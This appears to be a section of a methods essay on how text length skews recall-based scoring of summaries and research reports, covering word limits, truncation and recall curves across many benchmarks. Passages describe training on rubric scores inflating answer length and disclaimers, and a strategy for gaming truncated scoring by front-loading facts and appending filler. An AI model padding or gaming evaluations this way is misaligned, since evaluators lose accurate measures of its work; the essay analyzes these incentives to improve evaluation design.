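The correlation of 0.79 between length and recall also reflects differences in model ability, and it varies widely between groups of models. It is above 0.99 among the six open-source models, whose summaries averaged 264 to 391 words, but only 0.08 among the six proprietary models, whose summaries averaged 476 to 943 words. Extra words may help most when a summary is short, as the recall curve would suggest, or the open-source models that wrote more may also have been more capable. Six models per group are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

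Much longer summaries can add little to recall. On the shortest cases, GPT-5 averaged 960 words, about twice as many as the human experts, and reached a recall of 62.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63.6 with 405 words. GPT-5 often wrote a sectioned list instead of the narrative requested in the prompt, and 18.6 percent of its text concerned things outside the 26 checklist items, compared with 11.1 percent for the experts. Across all cases, GPT-5 ranks second of the 12 models on recall but fifth on F1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks third on recall and first on F1.

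The length of the reference also affects recall. The experts' summaries grew from an average of 470 words for the shortest cases to 1,339 for the longest, and a longer reference usually contains more key facts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 614 words on the shortest cases and 779 on the longest, but its recall dropped from 63.3 to 41.9. The longest cases are also harder in other ways, so the reference can't account for the whole drop. Still, 600 words may be enough to cover one reference and far too few for another, which a single figure for the effect of length doesn't show.

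Asking every model for the same length is one way to separate a model's performance from its usual length. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, reran seven models on 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words. Not all the models kept to the target, but their average lengths became much closer. They still differed in coverage, and some changed rank. Length may therefore have influenced the original ranking, although with 24 cases some of the changes could also be due to chance.

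### Overall quality grades

Longer reports don't necessarily get better grades when the judge assesses quality more broadly. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 reports from 16 systems on 50 expert-level tasks. GPT-5.2 graded each report from 1 to 10 on fixed rubric items covering areas such as reasoning, structure and writing. The correlation between length and average grade was −0.02. The rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically significant with so many reports but very small.

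Strong effects in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, so Han and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each task. It was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks, below −0.2 on 4 and above 0.2 on 10. With only 16 reports per task, chance alone would produce about that much variation.

This doesn't contradict the slopes that Wang and colleagues found, because the *DEER* grades measure more than completeness. Some items measure whether the required parts of a report are present, but many assess how well the author handled them, and a long report has more room for weak arguments and poor organization. A report can therefore become more complete without earning a higher overall grade. The analysis also pools systems of very different ability. If some weaker systems wrote the longest reports, that could hide a benefit from length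 within each system.

Very long reports may lose points. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compared four commercial research systems. Gemini's reports averaged over 9,000 tokens and Perplexity's 1,245. Gemini did well on the individual quality dimensions but had the lowest overall quality score, and the paper suggests that the judge may have marked its reports down for their length. With only four systems, this is a guess, but it fits the finding from machine translation that judges can become less reliable on long texts.

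### Length under training pressure

The studies described so far looked at models that weren't trained to raise the score being measured. Training a model on a rubric score directly rewards whatever raises that score. As Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model this way on medical questions, the average length of its answers nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

In this training, criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the rubric weight. The share of these that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. Criteria that an answer meets by avoiding something, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6 percent of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

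Mahmoud and colleagues checked the link with length on 500 questions, comparing answers to each question from eight stages of training. They subtracted each question's average so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't affect the result. The correlation between length and satisfying the criteria was 0.525 for presence criteria and −0.005 for absence criteria.

The researchers found the same pattern on HealthBench, which they hadn't used in training. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 40.6 to 49.3 percent. Absence criteria carried more weight in HealthBench, at 22.5 percent, and their satisfaction again hardly changed.

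The model's longer answers contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The largest improvement was on safety disclaimers, which a model can easily add to almost any medical answer. The share of disclaimer criteria satisfied rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, while the share for criteria that require a specific assertion rose less, from 21.1 to 33.7 percent.

As Mahmoud and colleagues point out, these correlations don't show that length caused the gains. Training may have taught the model which facts to mention, and mentioning them takes space. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with the score. Isolating the effect of length would require training a second model with the same rewards and a length limit, then comparing the two.

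### Padding, content and preference for length

Converting the main results to points per doubling of length makes them easier to compare, but it assumes that each doubling has the same effect. For legal summaries, the figures are slopes fitted to the models' average recall. The padding estimate is extrapolated from a 40 percent increase in text, so its interval is wide.

| Comparison | Points per doubling |
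|---|---|
| Financial reports, DeepSeek judge (Wang and colleagues) | 6.4 |
| Financial reports, GPT-6-luna judge (Wang and colleagues) | 4.0 |
| Irrelevant text added to financial reports, DeepSeek judge (Wang and colleagues) | 2.3 (−1.9 to 6.6) |
| Exam answers, longer-writing model against shorter-writing model (Lin) | 0.6 |
| Recall of legal summaries, all 12 models (Dou and colleagues) | 10.6 |
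| Recall of legal summaries, 6 proprietary models (Dou and colleagues) | 0.1 |
| Presence criteria before and after training (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 10.1 |
| Presence criteria on HealthBench before and after training (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 11.8 |

The three largest figures come from comparisons in which the longer texts probably had other advantages, because stronger models had written many of them or training had taught the model what to include. The estimates are closer to zero where those advantages were smaller or absent. Much of the correlation between length and recall therefore probably reflects added content, and the deletion experiment shows directly that scores depend on content.

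The evidence on padding is narrower. Irrelevant and duplicated text raised scores little or not at all with two judges that first select the relevant passages, but a judge that reads the whole text might score it differently. The most important untested case is on-topic text that adds no information, because that is what a model would most naturally write to fill space.

None of these studies shows that a judge with a list of key facts rewards length for its own sake. The two judges had different slopes on identical reports, which suggests that the choice of judge matters, perhaps by 2 or 3 points per doubling of length. For summaries, the evidence is mainly comparisons between models, which can't separate the effect of length from the writer's ability.

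## Setting a word limit before the model writes

An evaluator can state the same word limit in every system's prompt so that no system gains points by writing more. The model then has to select which facts to include. Plain recall does not penalize a sentence of background, but under a word limit that sentence leaves less room for key facts.

Suppose the evaluator asks the three invented systems to summarize the document again, this time in at most 120 words:

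| System (invented) | Words | Key facts stated | Recall | Recall at its own length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 118 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 125 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

B now has the highest recall. C, which led when each system chose its own length, ties with A. C also exceeded the limit by five words. A did not need to change its length because it had already written 120 words.

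In the notation of the recall formula, the task under a limit of L words is to

maximize Σ wᵢyᵢ, subject to length ≤ L

In *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008*, Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür treated summarization as an optimization problem of this kind. Their program picked whole sentences from the source, using the frequency of word sequences to judge what mattered. A second version, which could also pick shortened sentences, got high ROUGE scores but lower scores from human assessors. So a word limit rewards tightly packed text, which people don't always prefer.

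### Limits in the summarization contests

Contest organizers have set length limits for as long as they have scored summaries by recall. NIST's Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) began in 2001, and the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) later continued them.

| Contest | Limit per summary or report |
|---|---|
| DUC 2001 | 50, 100, 200 or 400 words |
| DUC 2003 | 10 or 100 words |
| DUC 2004 | 75 or 665 bytes |
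| DUC 2005 | 250 words |
| TAC 2008 and 2011 | 100 words |
| TREC retrieval-augmented generation, 2024 and 2025 | 400 words |
| TREC retrieval-augmented generation, 2026 | 1,024 words |
| TREC RAGTIME 2025 | 2,000 or 10,000 characters |
| TREC DRAGUN 2025 | 250 words |

The early figures come from a talk, *An Introduction to DUC-2004*. NIST's *DUC 2004* explains the rules. NIST modeled an application with a fixed amount of time or space for a summary. The application couldn't use anything beyond the limit, so NIST cut off the excess before scoring. A shorter summary would leave some of the space unused, so NIST gave no bonus for brevity.

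The organizers kept both rules in NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* and made the recall versions of two ROUGE scores official. Recall is a much more reasonable official score when no system can raise it by writing past the limit.

*Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak) describes two 100-word summaries per topic, and NIST's *TAC 2011 Summarization Track* also specifies 100 words. The guidelines from TREC (2024) and TREC (2025) set a maximum of 400 words, and TREC set 250 for DRAGUN, another of its report-writing tracks. Each limit applies equally to every system, but the limits differ in unit and in how much text they allow, and both choices affect the scores.

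### Maximum, target or range

An evaluator can ask for at most 120 words, exactly 120, at least 120, or a range such as 110 to 120. LIFEBench, a test of how well models follow length instructions, covers the first three. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that LIFEBench combines 360 tasks with these three kinds of instruction and ten lengths from 16 to 8,192, for 10,800 prompts.

A ten-word summary satisfies a maximum, so a maximum is easy to obey but doesn't guarantee similar lengths. An exact target would equalize lengths best, but it is the hardest instruction to follow because it leaves no margin. That is why *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses only the "equal to" prompts from LIFEBench to test 11 models. A range rules out very short summaries and still leaves some room to finish a sentence.

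A minimum word count does not stop a model from writing too much. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists minimums and overly generous maximums among the instructions that fail to keep GPT-5's answers short. A generous maximum also does little to control length in an evaluation. If most systems would write about 300 words, a limit of 400 affects only the few that would exceed it, and the rest still differ in length.

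### Words, characters or tokens

Words are the most natural unit for English, but a word limit has to define what counts as a word. NIST's 2005 rules count anything between two spaces as a word, so "well-organized" is one word and "well organized" is two. A writer can also use longer words without using up more of the limit. A character limit avoids both problems, and in English a byte limit is effectively the same, because each letter, space or punctuation mark normally takes one byte. But models seem to follow character limits less well, since *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior* reports that limits in characters or sentences are less reliable than limits in words.

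Counting between spaces fails for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. LIFEBench therefore uses words for English and characters for Chinese. Tokens exist in every language, but the amount of text in a token varies. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* gives the average length of about a million news articles in each of four languages, both in characters and in tokens from GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Dividing one by the other shows what a common limit would allow:

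| Language | Characters per token | Characters in 500 tokens | Tokens in 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 2,270 | 440 |
| Russian | 3.4 | 1,700 | 590 |
| Arabic | 3.2 | 1,600 | 630 |
| Chinese | 1.2 | 580 | 1,720 |

A limit of 500 tokens allows a Chinese summary about a quarter as many characters as an English one, while a limit of 2,000 characters allows it almost four times as many tokens. Neither limit is obviously fair, because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter. An evaluator comparing summaries across languages would do better to set a separate limit for each language, for instance based on the lengths of human translations of the same summaries. RAGTIME avoids the problem by requiring all reports to be in English, whatever the language of the sources.

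Tokenizers also differ between models, so 500 tokens of English from one model can be a longer text than 500 from another. *Length Value Model* switched LIFEBench from words and characters to each model's own tokens, and warns that the resulting scores are not comparable with the original ones.

Confusing words with tokens can cut a summary short by accident. According to settings listed by NIST, one entry to the 2025 TREC track told its model, Falcon-7B, to stay under 400 words but stopped it after 400 tokens. That is roughly 300 English words. The prompt also required a citation with a document identifier at the end of each sentence, which used up some of those tokens.

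### Headings and citations

Evaluators also have to decide what counts toward the limit. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), which tests six wordings of the same word-count request, counts everything the model outputs, including headings, formatting marks and any opening remark. This rule is simple to apply, but a model that writes headings or opens with "Here is your summary" has fewer words left for facts.

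Counting citations toward the word limit would discourage systems from giving sources. TREC's 2025 format puts them in a separate field from the sentences, so they don't use up the 400 words. This works only if the model keeps citations out of the text. NIST describes a 2024 entry whose developers ran a script to remove citations that the model had put in the wrong place and then recalculated the length.

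### One limit for every document

A fixed word limit is easy to state, but it is tighter for some documents than for others. For the lawsuits that Dou and colleagues used, a limit of 600 words would give a model 28 percent more words than the expert used on the shortest cases and less than half as many on the longest. Average recall across all the cases would then combine scores obtained under a loose limit with scores obtained under a tight one.

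Scaling the limit to the length of the reference summary would even this out. However, the model could then infer from the limit how much the expert found worth saying, which a user with a new document wouldn't know. An evaluator can scale the limit to the length of the source instead, but a source twice as long doesn't necessarily contain twice as many key facts.

Another option is to use several limits, as RAGTIME did by setting limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters for every report request. With the same automatic scoring method at both lengths, the two rankings of systems by coverage of key facts had a Kendall's τ of only 0.583, meaning that about one pair of systems in five switched order. Some of this is probably noise, as the organizers note, since the automatic and human rankings of the short reports agreed only about as well (0.549). Still, a ranking at one limit is weak evidence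 about the ranking at a limit five times as long.

### The 1,200-word rerun

The most informative experiment on setting a length in advance is in *DRBench Pro*, where seven models repeated 24 research tasks with a target of 1,200 words. The models, tools and copy of Wikipedia were the same both times, so the results are better evidence about length than a comparison between models that write long answers and models that write short ones.

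The score combines breadth, which is how well a report covers the main directions of a topic, with depth, which is how far it follows chains of related facts, rather than measuring recall alone. Both come from a judge's verdicts on about 306 criteria per task. A 1,200-word report has about four words for each criterion, so it can't come close to covering them all.

| Model | Score, own length | Score, 1,200-word target | Words, own length | Words, 1,200-word target |
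|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 49.11 | 43.31 | 2,252 | 1,198 |
| GLM 5.2 | 45.16 | 44.30 | 1,622 | 1,496 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.13 | 41.94 | 1,899 | 1,350 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.20 | 38.19 | 1,448 | 1,225 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.86 | 38.07 | 1,308 | 1,239 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 35.82 | 33.41 | 878 | 1,163 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.09 | 34.01 | 643 | 1,035 |

Qwen3.8 Max, which had written the most, cut its reports by almost half and lost 5.8 points, and GLM 5.2 moved into first place. At the other end, Gemma 4 wrote 61 percent more than before, gained 1.9 points and passed Qwen3.7 Plus. The gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 17.0 points to 10.9.

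GLM's first place is doubtful. It leads Qwen3.8 Max by one point, but its reports averaged 1,496 words, a quarter more than Qwen3.8 Max's. A straight line fitted to the seven changes in score and length gives a gain of about 4 points per doubling of length, with a standard error of 1.7. At that rate, GLM's extra words would add 1.3 points, slightly more than its lead. Gemma's rise is more convincing because it passed Qwen3.7 Plus with shorter reports, though its lead is only 0.6 points on 24 tasks.

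The fitted slope is close to the 4.0 to 6.4 points per doubling that Wang and colleagues found for financial reports. But length explains only part of the change in scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash shortened its reports by 15 percent and lost 5 points, where the fitted line predicts a loss of about 1. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote reports a third longer and still lost 2.4 points. Asking for a length may change how a model plans a report, and a second round of research can find different material.

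Large differences in ability remained under the word target. Qwen3.8 Max scored 5.2 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two wrote almost the same number of words.

DRBench Pro nevertheless keeps the unrestricted reports as its main test. It argues that covering more knowledge can legitimately take more space, and that a common length also requires models to compress and select, "changing the evaluation target". Its results support this. In a separate analysis of 24 tasks, reports without a common length already left out 47 percent of the criteria that the retrieved material fully covered. A limit makes the score depend more on what the model chooses to leave out and less on its research. Whether this is a drawback depends on whether the evaluator wants to test research or summarizing.

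### How well models keep to a length

A limit equalizes lengths only if models follow it. *BeLLMan* (2025) asked models to summarize 100 research papers in 100 to 1,000 words, ten times at each length. GPT-4o came closest to the requested lengths, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. Adding "exactly" to the prompt brought Gemma 3 27B much closer to the target.

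Small models can miss a requested length by a lot. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to summarize US government reports in 100 to 400 words, then repeated the test with lengths set in tokens. They also tried giving the models feedback by pausing them at the end of each sentence and inserting a running count into the text.

| Model | Average miss, tokens | Average miss, words | Within 10 words | Average miss with feedback, words | Within 10 words with feedback |
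|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 | 71 | 8% | 32 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 61 | 6% | 21 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 33 | 14% | 16 | 43% |

Without feedback, even the best of the three models came within 10 words of the target only 14 percent of the time. Llama was the most accurate when the target was in words and the least accurate when it was in tokens, so the choice of unit affects which model an evaluator would favor.

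Part of the problem is that the models can't accurately estimate how much they have written. When Xiao and colleagues gave each model its own summaries and asked how long they were, the errors grew with the length of the text. The success of the running count also suggests that the models have trouble tracking length.

Larger and newer models are better at keeping to a requested length. In the DRBench Pro rerun, four of the seven averaged within 4 percent of 1,200 words, although averages can hide individual reports that were far too long or too short. MiniMax M3 averaged 12 percent over and Gemma 4 averaged 14 percent under. Very long texts still seem difficult. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) gave models tasks of up to 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet specific constraints. No model delivered more than 40 of those 100.

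Length control can leave the quality of the writing almost unchanged, but some methods make it worse. With feedback at the ends of sentences, Qwen3-8B's average grade from a DeepSeek-V3 judge fell from 4.95 to 4.93 out of 5, and Llama's fell from 4.81 to 4.72. Xiao and colleagues also tested their own version of an earlier method, Markergen, which inserts counts in the middle of sentences. Llama then came within 10 words of the target 54 percent of the time, but its grade fell to 3.54. These grades cover coherence, consistency and relevance, so they don't show whether closer length control makes a summary leave out key facts.

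### What to do with overruns

C wrote 125 words in the example, five over the limit, and its score depends on what the evaluator does about them.

Rejecting the summary gives C a recall of 0 instead of 0.45. This is the surest way to enforce a limit, but it can hide differences in summarizing skill. A system with a recall of 0.50 that exceeds the limit on one summary in ten would average 0.45, the same as a weaker summarizer that always stays within the limit. If organizers reject overlong entries, they should let entrants check their files in advance. TREC (2025) provided a script that checks answers against its submission criteria.

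A penalty proportional to the overrun is milder. Multiplying C's recall by 120/125 gives 0.43. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and it has to be larger than the recall that the extra words can add. A system that states one more of the 20 key facts by going five words over gains 0.05 and loses only about 0.02, so this penalty would still reward overrunning.

Cutting off C's last five words leaves it with a score of 0.45, or 0.40 if those words complete a key fact. NIST truncated summaries this way in DUC, and RAGTIME does the same with reports. Truncation gives no credit for the excess, but a system that plans a longer text loses whatever it left for the end. One team's reports for RAGTIME's 2,000-character limit averaged 2,947 characters, so truncation removed about a third of an average report. Another team wrote about 10,700 characters whether the limit was 2,000 or 10,000, so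 assessors saw less than a fifth of its text under the shorter limit.

The evaluator can also send the summary back and ask for a shorter one. This is closest to what a person would do, and C would probably manage 120 words on a second attempt. But retrying gives some systems more attempts than others and hides how well each follows the limit the first time. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation* leaves a method based on repeated attempts out of most of its comparisons for this reason. An evaluator who allows retries should at least give every system the same number and report how many it used.

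### Unused space

A system can also lose points by stopping early. This was a problem from the first DUC. NIST's *Automatic baselines* describes two simple programs used there to summarize several documents. One took the opening words of the most recent document, and 23.3 percent of its 400-word summaries were too short. The other took the first sentence of each document in turn, and 86.7 percent of its 400-word summaries were too short because it ran out of first sentences.

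Modern systems also leave space unused. Under RAGTIME's limit of 10,000 characters, 11 of the 13 teams averaged less than the limit, and the median team average was about 5,800. Leaving space unused can lower a system's ranking. The organizers' own system averaged 1,319 characters under both limits and covered 49.8 percent of the key facts each time. That coverage ranked second among the short reports but thirtieth among the long ones, because other systems had used the extra space.

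Strict rules against overruns make the problem worse, since a system has to aim below the limit to avoid exceeding it. Suppose the lengths of a system's summaries vary around its target with a standard deviation of 10 percent. To stay under 400 words 95 percent of the time, it has to aim for about 344. At 4 points per doubling of length, aiming 56 words lower reduces its score by about 0.9 points. A system with precise length control avoids most of this loss, even if it is no better at choosing facts.

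NIST's argument for penalizing short summaries holds if the reader has set aside a full page, because the writer should have used it. But recall gives a system no credit for stating in 90 words the same nine key facts that another states in 120. It also doesn't penalize padding below the limit, so the safest strategy is to fill the space with anything that might match a key fact. A word range narrows the differences in length but doesn't remove this incentive.

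### Skill, obedience and habit

A score under a word limit therefore measures both how well a system chooses facts and how well it writes to length. Both abilities matter, and the combined score is fair, if users will also set word limits, as an editor with room for 120 words would. But if users will let the system choose its own length, the evaluator is penalizing systems for failing at a task they won't be given.

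The choice of limit also favors some systems. The 120-word limit was A's usual length, so A could write as it always does while C had to cut more than two-thirds of its text. With a 400-word limit, C could write as usual and A would have to find more to say. A might do that well, since it stated more key facts per word than C when both wrote at their own length, or it might have little left to add. Neither the results at 120 words nor C's lead at its own length shows which would happen.

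## Cutting finished summaries to length

An evaluator can let systems write summaries of any length and then show the judge at most the first 120 words of each. Truncation works on old summaries that nobody can regenerate, and it doesn't depend on how well a model counts words. The reasoning behind it predates language-model judges. In 2000, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* justified scoring answers by recall alone "if the responses are of roughly constant length", as they were in a TREC contest that capped answers at 50 or 250 bytes. But truncated summaries were written as longer texts, so their scores depend heavily on the order in which they present facts.

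### Where to cut

The procedure is short:

1. Remove anything that doesn't count toward the limit, such as citations.
2. Count the words, characters or tokens that remain.
3. If the count is within the limit L, leave the summary alone.
4. Otherwise keep the first L units, or only the full sentences that fit within them.
5. Give the result to the judge, with the same key facts and the same prompt as for any other summary.

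If the sentences have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the full-sentence version keeps the first k of them, where k is the largest number for which

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ ≤ L

Cutting at the exact word uses the full word limit but usually breaks a sentence, which can change its meaning. "The court dismissed the claims against the police chief" might become "The court dismissed the claims", and a judge could then mark the summary as stating that the whole case was over. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) includes a baseline that cuts news summaries at exactly 250 characters, and measures how many summaries don't end with a punctuation mark, which is an easy way to count broken endings.

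Stopping at the last full sentence avoids the problem but leaves part of the word limit unused. If sentences are 20 words long, the last full one ends about 10 words before the limit on average. With 40-word sentences the loss is about 20 words, so this rule favors summaries with short sentences. It also requires a program that can find where sentences end. Such a program can mistake the periods in "U.S." and "No. 24" for sentence endings, and a bulleted list may have no periods at all. If the first sentence is longer than the limit, the judge gets an empty summary unless the evaluator makes an exception.

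### Cutting by a ratio

A fixed count sets the same limit for every document. Proportional truncation uses a ratio instead, but only some ways of applying the ratio control length.

Keeping the same fraction of every summary doesn't make their lengths equal. Halving the three invented summaries leaves 60 words of A, 120 of B and 200 of C, so C is still 3.3 times as long as A. The ranking would probably stay the same. C states 8 key facts in its first 200 words and B states 7 in its first 120, so A would need at least 7 in its first 60 words to avoid last place.

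Cutting to a multiple of the reference or source length controls length because every system gets the same budget for a given document. The cut comes after the summary is written, so unlike an announced limit, it can't give the model information about how much the expert found worth saying. However, the cut may shorten the summaries of only some documents. On the shortest lawsuits that Dou and colleagues used, cutting at the experts' length would remove about a quarter of a typical Claude Sonnet 4 summary. On the longest lawsuits, the experts wrote much more than the model did, so the cut would probably leave most of its summaries unchanged.

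An evaluator can also remove the same share from each part of a text. If C's summary had four sections of 100 words, a 120-word budget would keep the first 30 words of each. The judge would see part of every section, but all four passages might be broken, and a writer could score higher by opening each section with a key fact.

GAVEL also makes a proportional cut, but to the court documents that the models read, not to the summaries they write. When a case is too long for a model, Dou and colleagues remove a proportional number of tokens from the end of each document, so a model that can read 128,000 tokens misses about three-quarters of a 512,000-token case. The checklist F1 of Gemma3 27B, which has that limit, fell by 19.7 points from the shortest cases to the longest, while that of GPT-4.1, which can read a million tokens, fell by 10.6. Gemma is also a weaker model, so the cut may not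 explain the whole difference. Cutting the input can lower recall, because a summarizer can't report facts from pages it never received, but it doesn't equalize the lengths of the texts given to the judge.

### The invented systems at three lengths

The table shows how many of the 20 key facts each system states within a given number of words, with recall in parentheses.

| System (invented) | First 120 words | First 200 words | Uncut |
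|---|---|---|---|
| A (120 words) | 9 (0.45) | 9 (0.45) | 9 (0.45) |
| B (240 words) | 7 (0.35) | 10 (0.50) | 12 (0.60) |
| C (400 words) | 5 (0.25) | 8 (0.40) | 14 (0.70) |

From first to last, the summaries rank A, B, C at 120 words; B, A, C at 200 words; and C, B, A without a cut. Cutting moves C from 25 points ahead of A to 20 points behind it, although the wording of both summaries is otherwise unchanged and the judge makes no mistakes.

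Each column is one point on a curve of recall against length. An evaluator who cut only at 120 words would report that A is the best summarizer and miss that B overtakes it by 200 words. The curve also shows how densely each system writes. C states three to four key facts per 100 words throughout, while A states 7.5. C therefore wins only because its summaries are longer, which isn't obvious from its uncut score.

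A's curve is flat after 120 words because its summary ends there. A longer summary from A might have covered more, so a plot should mark where each summary ends. The flat part still matters for readers who have to use the summaries as they are, since those with time for 200 words get nothing more from A after the first 120.

### Recall at several lengths

A curve doesn't have to cost much more than a single score. Suppose the judge reports where in the summary each key fact first appears, and let pᵢ be the number of words up to the end of the sentence that completes fact i. Recall within the first L words is then

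R(L) = Σ wᵢ·[pᵢ ≤ L] / Σ wᵢ

where the bracket is 1 if the fact appears in time and 0 if it doesn't. One reading gives the whole curve, and the curve can never fall as L grows. The alternative is to cut the summary at each length and run the judge again. That costs more, and random variation in the verdicts can make recall appear to drop when text is added. But it does ensure that the judge can't use a later sentence to make sense of an earlier one, which a single reading of the full text allows.

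TREC tried recall curves with human assessors in 2006. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006) describes a task with 30 complex questions, such as what evidence there is that drugs move from Mexico to the United States. Each system returned a list of text passages, with the best passage first, totaling at most 7,000 characters without spaces. Assessors marked the first passage that contained each nugget. NIST recorded the running length and the weighted recall after every passage, rounded the length up to the next 100 characters, and averaged recall over the questions at each length. For example, if a system reached a recall of 0.25 after 168 characters, NIST counted that recall at 200 characters.

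TREC's *QA track, ciQA final task results* give the numbers for one entry:

| Characters | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted recall | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.203 |

From 500 characters on, each doubling of length added between 4 and 5 points. That is close to the 4.0 to 6.4 points per doubling in the financial reports, although the texts and the scoring have little in common. The scores at every length come from the same set of answers, so differences in ability between writers can't explain the rise. The order of the passages does affect the curve, because it rises faster at first and then levels off more when a system puts its best material first.

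The curves sometimes ranked systems differently from the track's main score, an F-score that combines recall with a penalty for length. An entry from the University of Waterloo had a slightly higher F-score than a simple baseline (0.268 to 0.264), but the curves showed the baseline delivering more information in the same amount of text. The baseline used the question as a search query, kept sentences that shared a content word with it, and dropped those that an assessor had marked as irrelevant. Dang and colleagues report the difference but don't explain it.

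Jimmy Lin (2007), in *Is Question Answering Better Than Information Retrieval?*, argues that different parts of the curve matter for different tasks. Recall at a short length matters to someone who must produce a report in 30 minutes, and recall at a long length matters to someone writing an article by the end of the day. Lin used these curves to compare question-answering systems with an ordinary search engine. Most of the systems returned far less text than the search engine, so he extended their answers to 10,000 characters with the search engine's output. Every curve then reaches the same length, but any gain in recall after the end of a system's original answer comes from the search engine's text.

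In these tests the systems differed most at intermediate lengths. They barely differed at short lengths, because little information fits into a short extract, and the best systems had only a small advantage at very long lengths. Jimmy Lin studied systems that copied sentences, and current models can fit more information into a short text, so the pattern may not hold for them. Still, it is a reason to avoid a very short or very long cutoff if an evaluator can use only one.

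### A cut is not a rewrite

When the evaluator asked B for a summary of at most 120 words, the result contained 10 key facts. The first 120 words of B's ordinary summary contain only 7. The difference is larger for C, at 9 facts versus 5, and there is none for A. B therefore ranks first when the models are told the 120-word limit, but A ranks first when their ordinary summaries are cut to that length.

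B does better when it is told the limit in advance because it can leave out background and merge sentences. Truncation removes the second half of a summary that B wrote to a longer length, along with 5 of its 12 key facts. It measures what readers would get if they stopped after 120 words, which is right for a preview that displays only the opening of a summary but is a poor measure of how well B would write a 120-word summary.

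In *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers* (2025), an ordinary model scored 27.0 on ROUGE-1 after the researchers truncated its overlong outputs, while a different model that controlled length as it wrote scored 28.7. The difference could come from the models as well as from the truncation.

### Which summaries lose, and how to exploit the rule

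Truncation removes the most important information when a summary's key facts come late. If a model summarizes a lawsuit chronologically, the filing date comes first and the settlement last, so a cut keeps the date and loses the more important settlement. Some summaries open with context, such as 80 words on a disease before the results of a drug trial. Others cover a subject theme by theme. If a 400-word report gives 100 words to each of four themes, cutting it to 120 words keeps the first theme and a fifth of the second. The judge then marks the facts under the last two themes as missing, however well the full report covers them.

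Dou and colleagues point out that news articles often put the most important information near the beginning, while novels usually present events in sequence. A model that imitates news style therefore has an advantage under truncation, even if it is no better at identifying what matters. But deciding what comes first is part of summarizing, and busy readers do stop early. I think penalizing summaries that put important information late is reasonable if the intended readers are likely to stop early, and hard to defend if they will read the whole summary.

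The invented systems put their facts only slightly toward the front. If C's 14 key facts were spread evenly over its 400 words, about 4 would fall within the first 120, but 5 do. B would have 6 there with an even spread, but it has 7. An evaluator can run this check on real summaries to see whether a system scores low because its summaries contain few facts or because they place them late.

A system can also exploit the rule by writing the main facts first. C could put its 120-word version, with its 9 key facts, in front of its usual 400 words. If that version stays within the limit this time, C's recall under a 120-word cut would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, level with A's. The full text would be 520 words long and repeat many of the facts. C could also follow the dense opening with filler or mistakes without lowering its recall, since the cut removes that part before judging.

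Keeping the cut secret helps only until developers learn about it, such as from published code. TREC's 2006 rule that the best passage had to come first at least gave every team the same instruction. A recall curve would reveal the trick, because C's recall would climb steeply for 120 words and then stay flat as the text became repetitive. The evaluator can also have a judge check the uncut text for false statements, which removes the incentive to be careless after the cut.

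### How readers and judges treat cut-off text

In its early work on summarizing books, OpenAI truncated summaries that exceeded a token limit before showing them to people. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People compared pairs of summaries, and their choices became the training signal. The limit was 128 tokens for a passage summary, 192 at the next level and 384 above that.

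The summaries rarely reached these limits. A limit also doesn't stop people from preferring the longer of two summaries that both fit, in which case a model would learn to fill the space. Wu and colleagues therefore told people to judge how well each summary used its own length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, they had to say which made better use of its tokens. Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on quality in this work, probably more because of the instruction than the truncation, which seldom happened.

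A person can usually see that a text has been cut off and allow for it. A language-model judge might mark the summary down for its broken ending, or it might not detect the cut. A judge with a list of key facts should in principle ignore the ending, because the facts before the cut are still there, but there is little evidence on whether judges ignore it in practice.

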